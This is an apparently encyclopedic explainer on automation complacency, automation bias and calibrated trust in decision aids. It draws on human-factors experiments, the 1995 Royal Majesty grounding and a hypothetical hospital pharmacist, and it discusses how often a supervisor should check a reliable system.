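# Automation complacency, integrity and process trust: how people rely on automated decision aids, and what follows for overseeing AI

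## What are automation complacency, automation bias and trust in automation?

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable automated system to check it less than the situation calls for, and so to miss its failures. Automation bias is the related tendency to use a system's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it themselves. Psychologists and engineers first encountered both problems in cockpits and industrial control rooms. Much of the later work concerns decision aids, which give a person warnings, recommendations or finished analyses while the person stays responsible for the decision. Researchers who study trust in automation ask why people rely on such systems and when they are right to.

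### A pharmacist and her checking aid

In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist approves several hundred prescriptions a day, and a decision aid screens each one first. The aid checks the dose against the patient's weight and kidney function, and checks for interactions with other drugs and for recorded allergies. It has worked well for two years. The pharmacist signs every approval and is responsible for it.

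A doctor prescribing methotrexate, a drug for arthritis and some cancers, enters a weekly dose as a daily one, which can kill the patient. Before the hospital bought its automated aid, she would have worked through the dose herself. This time the aid shows no warning, and she approves the order without checking. Researchers call this an omission error, meaning that she failed to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. Automation complacency is the gradual decline in her checking over the two years in which the aid worked well.

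In the afternoon, a warning comes up that an antibiotic dose is too high for a patient with failing kidneys. The warning is based on last week's blood test. This morning's result, two clicks away in the same chart, shows that the kidneys have recovered. She halves the dose, and the infection gets worse. This is a commission error, because she followed wrong advice although contrary evidence was available.

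The aid can also fail even when its advice is correct. Suppose a doctor orders amoxicillin, a penicillin, and the screen shows "allergy record checked, no allergy found", but the link to the allergy database was down and the aid never opened the record. The patient may well have no allergy, in which case the verdict is correct, the prescription is safe, and no harm will draw attention to the missing step. The failure is in how the aid reached its verdict, and the pharmacist cannot detect it from the verdict or the line on the screen. The same fault could cause another patient, who is allergic to penicillin, to be given it.

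Complacency and automation bias overlap, though researchers long treated them as separate subjects. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the studies on both and concludes that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they do all day in a pharmacy. Automation bias produces omission errors as well as commission errors, so the methotrexate case may involve both complacency and automation bias. Studies have found both effects in experts as well as beginners. According to the review, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

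### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

She stopped checking partly because she trusts the aid. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the aid do the work or following its output.

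The distinction comes from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who described a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. The pharmacist believes that the aid caught every bad dose last month, so she trusts it and intends to leave the dose arithmetic to it. Whether she does so also depends on other factors, which according to Lee and See include workload, self-confidence, awareness of the situation, and the time and effort it takes to engage the automation.

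So she may trust the aid completely and still bypass it, because a surgeon needs a drug within a minute and the screening takes two. Her colleague on the late shift has little trust in the aid but clicks through its approvals anyway, because he is alone with eighty orders waiting. A specialist who has dosed chemotherapy for twenty years may trust the aid but trust herself more. A hospital that counts how often its staff accept the aid's output therefore learns how much they rely on it, but little about how much they trust it.

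Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention in Ajzen and Fishbein's sequence. Their 1995 definition was the most widely used one when Lee and See wrote. Anyone who measures trust by what people do or intend to do can mistake the effects of a busy shift for a change of attitude.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Over-reliance, which the older literature calls misuse, means relying on a system where its capability does not warrant it. Disuse means neglecting a system that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the controllers' benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues wrote in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, that people often both misuse and disuse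 automation.

Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. A person who trusts the system more than that overtrusts it, and one who trusts it less distrusts it. Lee and See also describe the resolution of trust, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a software update makes the pharmacist's aid much worse and her trust hardly changes, her trust has low resolution, even if it was well calibrated before the update.

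### Where the subject came from

The word "complacency" entered the field through NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of aviation incidents and used the word as a category for sorting them. The reporting system's 1976 coding manual, quoted in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lapse of vigilance and rests on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The paper credits Earl Wiener, writing in 1981, with the idea that over-reliance on automation may produce complacency in pilots.

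Wiener questioned the term in the title of his 1981 paper, "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?", which Aerossurance's *Complacency* lists. An earlier definition on the same page blames complacency on experience, training and knowledge, which ought to prevent accidents. A decade after Wiener's paper, Parasuraman and colleagues still called the term poorly defined. SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, relays the harsher criticism that complacency is a folk model so loose that an investigator can find it anywhere. It also lists things that writers have equated with complacency, from overconfidence to loss of situation awareness.

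The critics have a point about the older usage, because "self-satisfaction" is a guess about a pilot's state of mind, usually made after a crash. Defining complacency in terms of checking is better because an observer can count checks. But this definition doesn't specify how much checking a situation calls for, and researchers disagree about that.

Two years after Wiener's paper, the London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) shifted attention from the operator's character to the operator's job in *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with process plants. She argued that designers who think of people as unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

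Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators used to arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to work this out, but someone who has to step in at once doesn't have that time.

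Bainbridge cited Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Asking operators to keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

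Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, nobody can follow its reasoning in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, so checking the computer's decisions is, in her words, "an impossible task". She concluded that where people must monitor the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

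*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on other people's experiments and on plant experience, and it applies to some jobs better than to others. The pharmacist can recalculate one dose by hand in two minutes, but she doesn't have time to do that several hundred times a day. With the allergy record, her position is closer to the plant operator's, because there is no sign of the failure.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse and disuse (the last two as defined above), and abuse. By use they meant that operators choose to switch the automation on or off. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that designers often cause the false alarms by ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and that a pharmacist's aid flags all 10 along with 5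 per cent of the safe ones. She then sees about 500 false warnings and 10 true ones. Because only about one warning in fifty is right, she learns to ignore the aid, even though it catches every dangerous prescription.

Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. Suppose the hospital buys the aid and then halves the number of pharmacists. The one who remains may well over-rely on the aid, but the hospital's decision came first. Parasuraman and Riley held that this sort of abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

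### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. At 22:25 the next evening, with 1,509 people aboard, it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The official account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

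About 52 minutes into the voyage the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, as its makers had intended: it estimated the position from the ship's speed and compass heading, with no correction for wind or current. The wind then pushed the ship slowly west. The crew failed to notice for "more than 34 hours" by the NTSB's count, which fits the time since departure; from the fault itself it was about thirty-three and a half. (Lee and See give 24 hours, which is too short.)

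The receiver signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps, then showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a display about three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. Every hour the officers plotted the GPS coordinates on the chart, yet all of them testified that they had not seen the letters. This is close to what Bainbridge said about the log. The plotting looked like a check but verified nothing, because it used the same source as the map on the console.

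The autopilot had a louder alarm, which sounded if its own dead-reckoned position differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was dead reckoning too, both devices calculated their positions from the same compass and speed log. The positions matched, so the alarm did not sound for the rest of the voyage.

The receiver also kept labelling its data as GPS data. It set a flag marking the data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed the autopilot to read that flag, so the console displayed an estimated position just as it would have displayed one from satellites. The pharmacist's allergy line is the same kind of failure, because the screen displayed false information about how the system had reached its answer.

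As the ship neared land, evidence that the map was wrong began to appear. The chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he saw no need to because the displays showed the ship on course. The second officer, on the next watch, never found the following buoy but told the captain he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action. The NTSB concluded that the officers were "sailing the map display".

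In the terms of the pharmacist's case, missing the letters was an omission error, and holding course against the lookouts' reports was a commission error. But the accident is a poor example of complacency as simply a character flaw. The probable causes named by the NTSB were the officers' over-reliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them properly, faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. The GPS receiver had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer never connected it. Someone had left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero; at its usual setting it might have warned the bridge as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The ship also had a working Loran-C radio-navigation receiver, which could have given its true position. Two officers testified that they had compared it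 with the GPS, but the NTSB found that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

The autopilot's maker had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. It proposed automating the oversight as well.

The officers trusted the GPS because it had been accurate for years and they had good reason to think it better than the other instruments on board. But it had been accurate when its positions came from satellites, and on this voyage they came from somewhere else. A study that only counts how often people check an instrument will miss this. Researchers who study trust therefore also ask what people base their trust on, which could be the results a system has given them, how it works, what its builders made it for, or the integrity of whoever is responsible for it. They also ask whether that basis is sound, so that people's trust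 would fall if it were no longer warranted.

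## Why do trained, attentive people miss automation failures?

Accidents like the grounding of the Royal Majesty are weak evidence for complacency on their own. Investigators know that the crew missed the fault, but they can't compare that crew with one that sailed the same route without the automation. To measure the effect, psychologists had to choose when the automation would fail and count how many of the failures people caught. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind and presented them as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

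### Busy people and steady automation

Forty people each did four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept the aircraft on target (the tracking task) and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. At the same time, they had to monitor the same gauges as the routine and respond whenever it missed a malfunction.

The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5 per cent or 56.25 per cent, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for the others. The groups began to differ after about 20 minutes. Participants whose routine had constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four in five for those whose routine's reliability kept changing.

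Some people in the constant group had an automated routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so high-quality automation can't be the whole explanation. The automation's constancy seems to have mattered more than its quality. A plausible reason is that steady automation lets people settle on one way of dividing their attention, whereas automation that periodically gets worse keeps giving them a reason to check it again.

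When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or changing. Thackray and Touchstone had found much the same in 1989. Their participants watched a simulated air traffic control display for two hours with a computer aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed twice, once early and once late, and the participants, who had no other task, caught almost all of the failures.

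This result separates complacency from the fading attention that Mackworth found in his vigilance studies. If boredom explained complacency, the people who only monitored should have done worst, but they did best, and the people who missed failures were busy with other tasks. The two problems can still occur together, and a half-hour session is too short to show what happens to a lone monitor on an eight-hour shift.

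The participants in these experiments were not professionals, but Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy repeated the work with experienced pilots in 1994 and found the same pattern.

Automation can make people more likely to miss a failure even when failures are rare. The experiments used equipment that missed one malfunction in eight, which no airline would accept, because they needed frequent failures to collect enough data. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail just once. People who had other tasks to do were more likely to miss that failure when the gauges were under automatic control than when they monitored them by hand, and a failure near the end of the session was easier to miss than one near the start. This measurement is cruder, though, because each participant either catches the one failure or misses it.

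Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also tested how well people detect a single failure, in two studies that ran over three sessions. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. The experimenters varied the system's reliability and how complex the displays were to monitor, and they measured trust. Monitoring got worse as reliability and trust went up, so making a system more dependable also makes its remaining failures harder for people to catch.

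In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley listed workload, reliability and consistency among the influences on monitoring, along with saliency, meaning how strongly the automation's indicators stand out. The small letters on the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver stood out very little.

### Failures in plain view

In the simulator experiments, participants had to discover for themselves that the routine had missed something. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on four years of work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment with a cleaner comparison. The experiment also appeared in a 1999 journal article with Mosier and Burdick. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button each time their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map.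 Half had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed events in a corner of the screen and gave instructions for responding to them. The other half had the same screen and events without the aid.

In 6 of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt when a response was needed, so people could make an omission error. In another 6, it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, so they could make a commission error. The experimenters had told the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right. A participant who remembered this could resolve every conflict by following the gauges and the map, which were on the same screen as the aid's message.

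People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong directives. Twenty-three per cent of them followed all 6, and only one person followed none.

Skitka also reported each group's average number of correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and on all 100 events. The remaining entries were calculated by subtraction.

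| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| 6 where the aid gave a wrong directive | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed, so they did better overall than those without it. But someone who obeyed every message and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, and the aided students scored 88.67. They caught some of the aid's failures but made about as many mistakes of their own on events where it was right, so having a person in charge of the aid added almost nothing to the total.

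(The report's discussion says that the aided group was 65 per cent accurate on the unannounced events. Missing 2.44 out of 6 leaves 59 per cent, and the entries in the table add up only if the 2.44 is correct. Sixty-five per cent is the share of wrong directives that people followed, and the figure probably slipped across from there.)

On average, the students underestimated the aid, so overestimating it doesn't explain why they missed its failures. They guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events and that about 82 per cent of its directives were accurate, when the true figure for both was 94 per cent. Evidently, knowing that a system makes mistakes isn't enough for a person to recognise when it is making one.

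Other beliefs were more closely related to errors. People who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of .44) and, more strongly, more commission errors (.66). The belief that the aid made their responses more accurate correlated similarly with both. The report contradicts itself on perceived reliability. Its correlations show that people who estimated more failures by the aid made fewer errors, but its text says that those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest. The correlations are more believable. However, all these answers come from a questionnaire given after the flights, and people who had just spent an hour following the aid may have been describing what they had done rather than why they did it.

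Undergraduates working for course credit also had little to lose, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials. The simulated flights included chances for both kinds of error. Some automated functions failed without an alert, and the pilots missed roughly half of these failures, even though the cockpit displays showed what had happened. In one scenario, a warning message reported an engine fire while the other engine indicators stayed normal, and pilots shut the engine down. When they later explained their decisions, they tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there.

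Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said of their own accord that they felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation double-checked more often and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Long experience did not protect pilots either, and other findings from this line of research suggest that experienced pilots can be more prone to omission errors.

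### A second person, a reminder and a warning

Cockpits normally have two people, and organisations often respond to this kind of error with training. In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether adding a co-pilot or training the crew reduced these errors, using 144 students in 48 one-person and 48 two-person crews. In the two-person crews, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the displays and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce 6 events and gave 6 wrong directives.

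Crews received one of three kinds of training. The experimenters told one group that they could verify the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and told another that they must. The third group also had to verify, and the experimenters explained to them what omission and commission errors were and how to prevent each. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

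None of this had any significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. Training reduced commission errors, but the second crew member and the "Verify" prompt made no difference to them. Crews who had only heard that they could verify followed 3.84 of the 6 wrong directives, while crews who knew about the two kinds of error followed 2.59. Although crews who had orders to verify followed 3.31, Skitka concluded that the order alone had not helped.

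Training cut one kind of error by about a third in students who had heard the warning minutes earlier, but they still followed more than two in five of the wrong directives. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* says in its abstract that training cannot prevent automation bias, which is a little too strong if it is taken to mean that training does nothing.

The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense because a wrong directive appears on the screen, and a person who has learned to be suspicious can respond by checking the gauge. When the aid fails to announce something, the person has no such cue. To catch what the aid missed, they have to keep checking the gauges unprompted, even though they nearly always find that all is well. The "Verify" prompt could never have reduced omission errors directly, because it appeared only when the aid announced something.

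### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey, centres on attention. It describes a person with several tasks, one automated and the rest manual, who can't watch them all closely. If the person neglects a manual task, things go wrong immediately and visibly, as when the target slides away from the joystick marker. Neglecting the automated task usually does no harm, because the automation is doing it. The person's attention therefore shifts towards the manual tasks, which can happen without a decision and without the person noticing.

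The shift can take two forms. In the first, the person looks less often, or not at all, at the raw information, such as the gauges that also feed the automation. Metzger and Parasuraman observed this in 2005 when they recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers working with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed, the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it.

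In the second form, the person looks but does not take in what is there. Duley and colleagues tested for this in 1997 by laying the automated gauges over the tracking display. People still missed failures, even though the gauges were in front of their eyes the whole time they were tracking. The second officer of the Royal Majesty, who acknowledged the lookouts' reports and sailed on, may be an example from outside the laboratory, though he may also have understood the reports and discounted them.

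The second form makes it hard to verify that people are checking. An employer can log that a pharmacist opened the allergy record, and an eye tracker could even show that her eyes rested on the right line, but neither would establish that she compared that line with the prescription. Asking people what they checked is not a safe substitute, because the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared were presumably sincere.

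The account also includes a feedback loop, in which people who miss failures come to trust the aid more and check it less, so they miss more. Suppose a pharmacist's aid makes 30 mistakes in a year and she notices only 10, the same proportion as people with steady automation noticed in the 1993 experiment. If most of the other 20 do no harm that anyone traces back to her, she will count those as times the aid was right. She then has reason to trust it a little more and check it a little less, and next year she may notice only 5 mistakes. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect and brings her attention back, at least for a while.

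Lee and See describe a similar feedback loop in more general terms. People who rely on automation learn from its displays how it behaves, and what they learn affects how much they trust it. Trust also replaces supervision where direct observation is impractical. This is useful in an organisation too complicated for anyone to watch all of it, but dangerous if the information needed to correct that trust would have come from supervision.

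The experiments support the first half of this account, the role of competing tasks, better than the second half, the loop. The role of competing tasks is about as well established as anything in the field, because the effect appears when people are busy and largely disappears when they are not. The loop is plausible, but Skitka's students thought their aid was less reliable than it was and still made the errors, so people can make these errors without overestimating the aid. An hour with an aid, after a clear warning that it will fail, may be too short for the loop to develop, though the pharmacist's two years might be long enough.

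In Skitka's data, students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, and they found the session just as difficult and reported just as much effort. This is also awkward for the idea that an aid frees attention for other tasks, because those tasks should then go better. Perhaps the tracking measure was too noisy to detect a small gain, or perhaps attention can drift away from an automated task without being put to use on another. If so, when a manager buys an aid to free people for other work, they may miss failures and still get no more of that work done.

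### Other explanations for the same errors

Inattention explains omission errors more naturally than commission errors. Someone who follows a wrong directive while the gauge beside it reads normal may not have looked at the gauge, which Skitka called a "short-circuited analysis". Or they may have read the gauge correctly but trusted the computer more. Making the gauge bigger or brighter might help in the first case but would do little in the second. Skitka therefore went on to study written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant, which presented the automated and the other information equally plainly and stated how reliable each was. Skitka also used them to test a third possibility, that people who see a warning prefer doing something to doing nothing, whoever or whatever the warning comes from.

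Another explanation attributes complacency to learning rather than attitudes. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* argues that researchers knew a good deal about when complacency occurs, and about how short returns to manual control can reduce it, but had no strong psychological theory of why it occurs. The paper simulates the operator with a connectionist model, a network of many simple units that learns by strengthening or weakening the connections between them. In a model of this kind, a person who sits through hundreds of events that the automation handles is practicing not responding. Monitoring can decline through that learning alone, without any change in what the person believes about the automation.

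This would help to explain why ordinary practice does not cure complacency, which is one of the review's firmer conclusions. Practice improves a skill when people get to use it and find out how they did. When people practice with reliable automation, there is almost never a failure to catch, and someone who misses one usually gets no feedback. The laboratory evidence is limited because the studies gave people little practice. Skitka's students had two five-minute practice trials, and Singh, Tiwari and Singh compared 30 and 60 minutes of training in 120 people without flying experience. The results with working pilots matter more here, since they had years of practice and still made the errors.

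Alberdi (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a cause, that the user trusted the computer too much, and so leads organisations to their usual responses of more training and changed procedures. Alberdi argued that several different mechanisms can produce errors that look like over-reliance, and that these responses do not address all of them. Systems that alert people to problems give the clearest example. A pharmacist checking an unusual but not obviously dangerous dose can reasonably treat the absence of a warning as some evidence that the dose is safe. If she approves it partly for that reason and it turns out to be harmful, she has made an omission error, even though she was paying attention and may have trusted the aid no more than it deserved.

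The objection applies to much of what people conclude from the experiments, but not to the experiments themselves, which record missed failures, not motives. Detection rates alone also can't settle the separate dispute over whether checking a reliable system less often is a mistake at all.

### Complacent people and complacent behaviour

In everyday speech complacency is a character trait, and older aviation usage, with its talk of "self-satisfaction", treated it as one. If that were right, employers could look for people who have less of it. Singh (1993), in *Individual-differences in monitoring failures of automation*, tested this with the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about people's attitudes to everyday automation such as cash machines and cruise control. The scale measures people's readiness to become complacent, not how they actually monitor the gauges.

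Twenty-four people without flying experience did the same three tasks as in the other 1993 experiments, and again detected fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. Among those with high scores on the questionnaire, people who scored higher tended to detect fewer failures (a correlation of –.42). This is what one would expect if the questionnaire measured something real, but if half of the 24 counted as high scorers, a correlation of that size among 12 people could easily be chance.

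The study also has a result that seems to point the opposite way. High scorers reportedly detected 53.4 per cent of the failures and low scorers only 18.7 per cent. Both results can be true if the high scorers did better than the low scorers as a group, but the most extreme high scorers did worse than the rest of their group. If the percentages are right, people whose scores suggested they were prone to complacency detected failures at nearly three times the rate of low scorers. One speculative explanation is that people at ease with automation found the simulator less of a strain and had more attention to spare. The study had too few participants to support firm conclusions from either result.

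The same study also found no relation between how introverted or extraverted people were and how well they monitored. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who described themselves as energetic and alert detected more failures than the others at first. Singh described the relation between these individual differences and monitoring as modest.

Part of the problem may be that the scale mixes different attitudes. Psychologists later wrote new questions that separated people's wish to hand work over to automation when busy from their attitude to monitoring it. Only the monitoring questions were significantly related to how complacent people said they would be in hypothetical situations, and people may not behave as they say they would.

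Parasuraman and Manzey treated a person's tendency toward complacency as one of several influences on attention. In experiments, the situation matters much more. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh could produce or eliminate the effect by changing how many tasks people had, and could weaken it by varying the automation's reliability every ten minutes. No questionnaire has predicted who will miss a failure nearly as well as knowing how busy that person is. A hospital that screened its pharmacists for complacency but gave each of them several hundred prescriptions a day would probably be addressing the smaller part of the problem.

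## Is checking a reliable system less often a mistake?

If a pharmacist's automated aid almost never errs, she could put the time she spends rechecking its work to better use. Once the aid is reliable enough, she ought to check it less. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to the complacency research on these grounds, first with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and then alone in 2003. He argued that a missed failure proves complacency only if the person checked the system less often than an optimal monitor would have. Most of the experimenters had counted missed failures without working out how often an optimal monitor would have checked.

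Moray and Inagaki also disliked the blame implied by the word "complacency". They wrote, as quoted by Aerossurance, that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". For example, an officer on the Royal Majesty could have looked around the bridge as often as was sensible and still missed the small letters on the GPS receiver.

### The best rate of looking

Moray called optimal monitoring "eutactic". As Lee and See summarise the idea, eutactic monitoring balances the time and effort of checking against the probability of a failure. Someone who checks less often than this is complacent, while someone who checks more often is too sceptical and their other work suffers.

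Engineers were calculating how often a supervisor should check a process well before psychologists studied complacency. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gave a procedure for deciding how long to wait between checks, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls each time using the best information he has. To value a check in advance, the supervisor considers what he might see and what he would do in each case, then estimates how much better the result would be, on average, than if he did not check.

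A much simpler calculation than Sheridan's shows why reliable systems need fewer checks. Suppose each check takes c minutes, the system fails f times an hour, and each hour of unnoticed failure does as much harm as losing h minutes of work. Checking every T hours takes c/T minutes an hour. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so failures lose the equivalent of f × h × T/2 minutes an hour. The total is lowest when T = √(2c/(f × h)). With c = 2, h = 1,000 and one failure every 1,000 hours, the best interval is 2 hours. If failures become a hundred times rarer, it is 20 hours.

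Someone who follows this rule with the more reliable system will take 10 hours on average to notice a failure. If a failure does all its damage in the first hour, they will nearly always be too late, even though they did what was best given the information they had. Similarly, a person in a flight simulator who looks at a gauge every 20 seconds will miss half of the malfunctions that show for only 10 seconds, and looking more often would mean neglecting the tracking and fuel tasks. Lee and See therefore offer eutactic monitoring as an alternative to excessive trust in explaining why busy people miss failures, but they do not choose between the two explanations.

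### Measuring the checks themselves

Counting missed failures can't show whether people check too little, so Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured checking directly. They gave people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. Verifying each diagnosis required a particular set of readings, and the researchers counted how many of these each person looked at. This measure depends only on the checks a person makes, whatever happens afterwards, so someone who accepts a diagnosis without verifying it has checked too little even if the diagnosis is correct.

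This answers only part of Moray's objection, because complete verification is the right standard only if checks take no time or effort, or if verifying the diagnosis is the person's job. A person with other urgent work might be right to skip some readings. Bahner and colleagues could show that people had not verified the aid's diagnosis, but this measure alone could not establish that people had divided their time badly.

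The older experiments are better evidence against optimal monitoring than Moray's objection suggests, because they compared groups. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored steady routines poorly, even when the routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Anyone who checked according to the odds of a failure should have watched such a routine most closely. Lee and See describe a later experiment in which some participants took over monitoring the engine display for 10 minutes, then detected substantially more automation failures than people whose monitoring stayed automated throughout. Both groups had the same other tasks, so it is hard to see how both could have been monitoring optimally. However, the 10 minutes may have made people better at recognising a malfunction rather than more inclined to look for one.

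*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* comes closest to the test that Moray asked for. It sets out an optimal way of sampling the displays in a flight simulation with one automated task, and assigns a penalty to the way each participant divided their attention. The optimal strategy was the same at every level of automation reliability in the experiment. This is surprising, but it would make sense if a glance takes so little time, and a missed malfunction is so serious, that the glance is worth taking at any of those levels.

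Applying the model to data from an earlier experiment gave mixed results. By the model's measure, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time. The paper concludes that complacency therefore does not explain their poor performance overall. This is a good argument against the idea that people become lax as they get used to the automation. It is weaker against complacency in the sense of checking less than the situation calls for, since someone who starts far below the best rate can improve and still end up below it. Knowing that a strategy was inefficient also doesn't show what was wrong with it, because looking too often, or at the wrong display, can be as wasteful as looking too seldom.

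### What a check is worth to the pharmacist

The pharmacist makes a separate decision about each order, so her calculation is simpler than the supervisor's. Let p be the chance that an order the aid has passed contains an error, d the chance that her check finds it, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. On average a check saves p × d × L, so it is worth doing when that is greater than c.

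Suppose p is 1 per cent, d is 0.8 and a check takes 2 minutes. On average, she will find one error in every 125 checks, which take 250 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if missing an error is worse than losing 250 minutes of work. If p is 0.1 per cent, she needs 1,250 checks to find an error, and the threshold rises to 2,500 minutes, or nearly 42 hours.

If the typical error is a wrong pack size that takes an hour to fix, she should not check for it at either error rate. Some errors will get through, but she will still have been right not to check. Lee and See make the general point that it may be appropriate to rely on imperfect automation even though some outcomes will be wrong.

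### Whose loss, and whose estimate

The calculation is harder to use as a defence of checking less often when an error can injure someone. The pharmacist spends the 2 minutes, but the patient suffers most of the loss, so the pharmacist will set L far too low if she counts only the trouble an error would cause her. Suppose that one missed error in a thousand costs a patient 20 years of life, and that a minute of the patient's life counts for no more than a minute of the pharmacist's work. Twenty years is about 10.5 million minutes, so the average loss per missed error is about 10,500 minutes, more than four times the higher threshold. On these assumptions, she should check every order.

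A pharmacist can't check every order if she has 300 a day, because the checks alone would take 10 hours. The hospital decides how many pharmacists to employ, so if it leaves her no time for checks that are clearly worth making, the hospital is mostly responsible for the under-checking.

Her estimate of p may also be wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that the aid's error rate is below 1 per cent, someone has to check about 300 orders thoroughly and find nothing wrong. For 0.1 per cent, they have to check about 3,000, which takes 100 hours at 2 minutes each. If the pharmacist notices only a third of the aid's errors, a true rate of 1 per cent will look like a third of 1 per cent, and her threshold will be 750 minutes when it should be 250. Anyone who checks less because p seems low also collects less of the evidence that could show it is higher.

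People can make this mistake even when they would suffer the loss themselves. Aerossurance, drawing on a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes a near miss near Doncaster in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from a work site without incident while trains were running, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch. All of them later agreed that complacency was a factor. They were estimating a risk from one good outcome, although they were not relying on automation. If the walk had a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss, about 99 teams in 100 would have finished their first walk feeling just as reassured.

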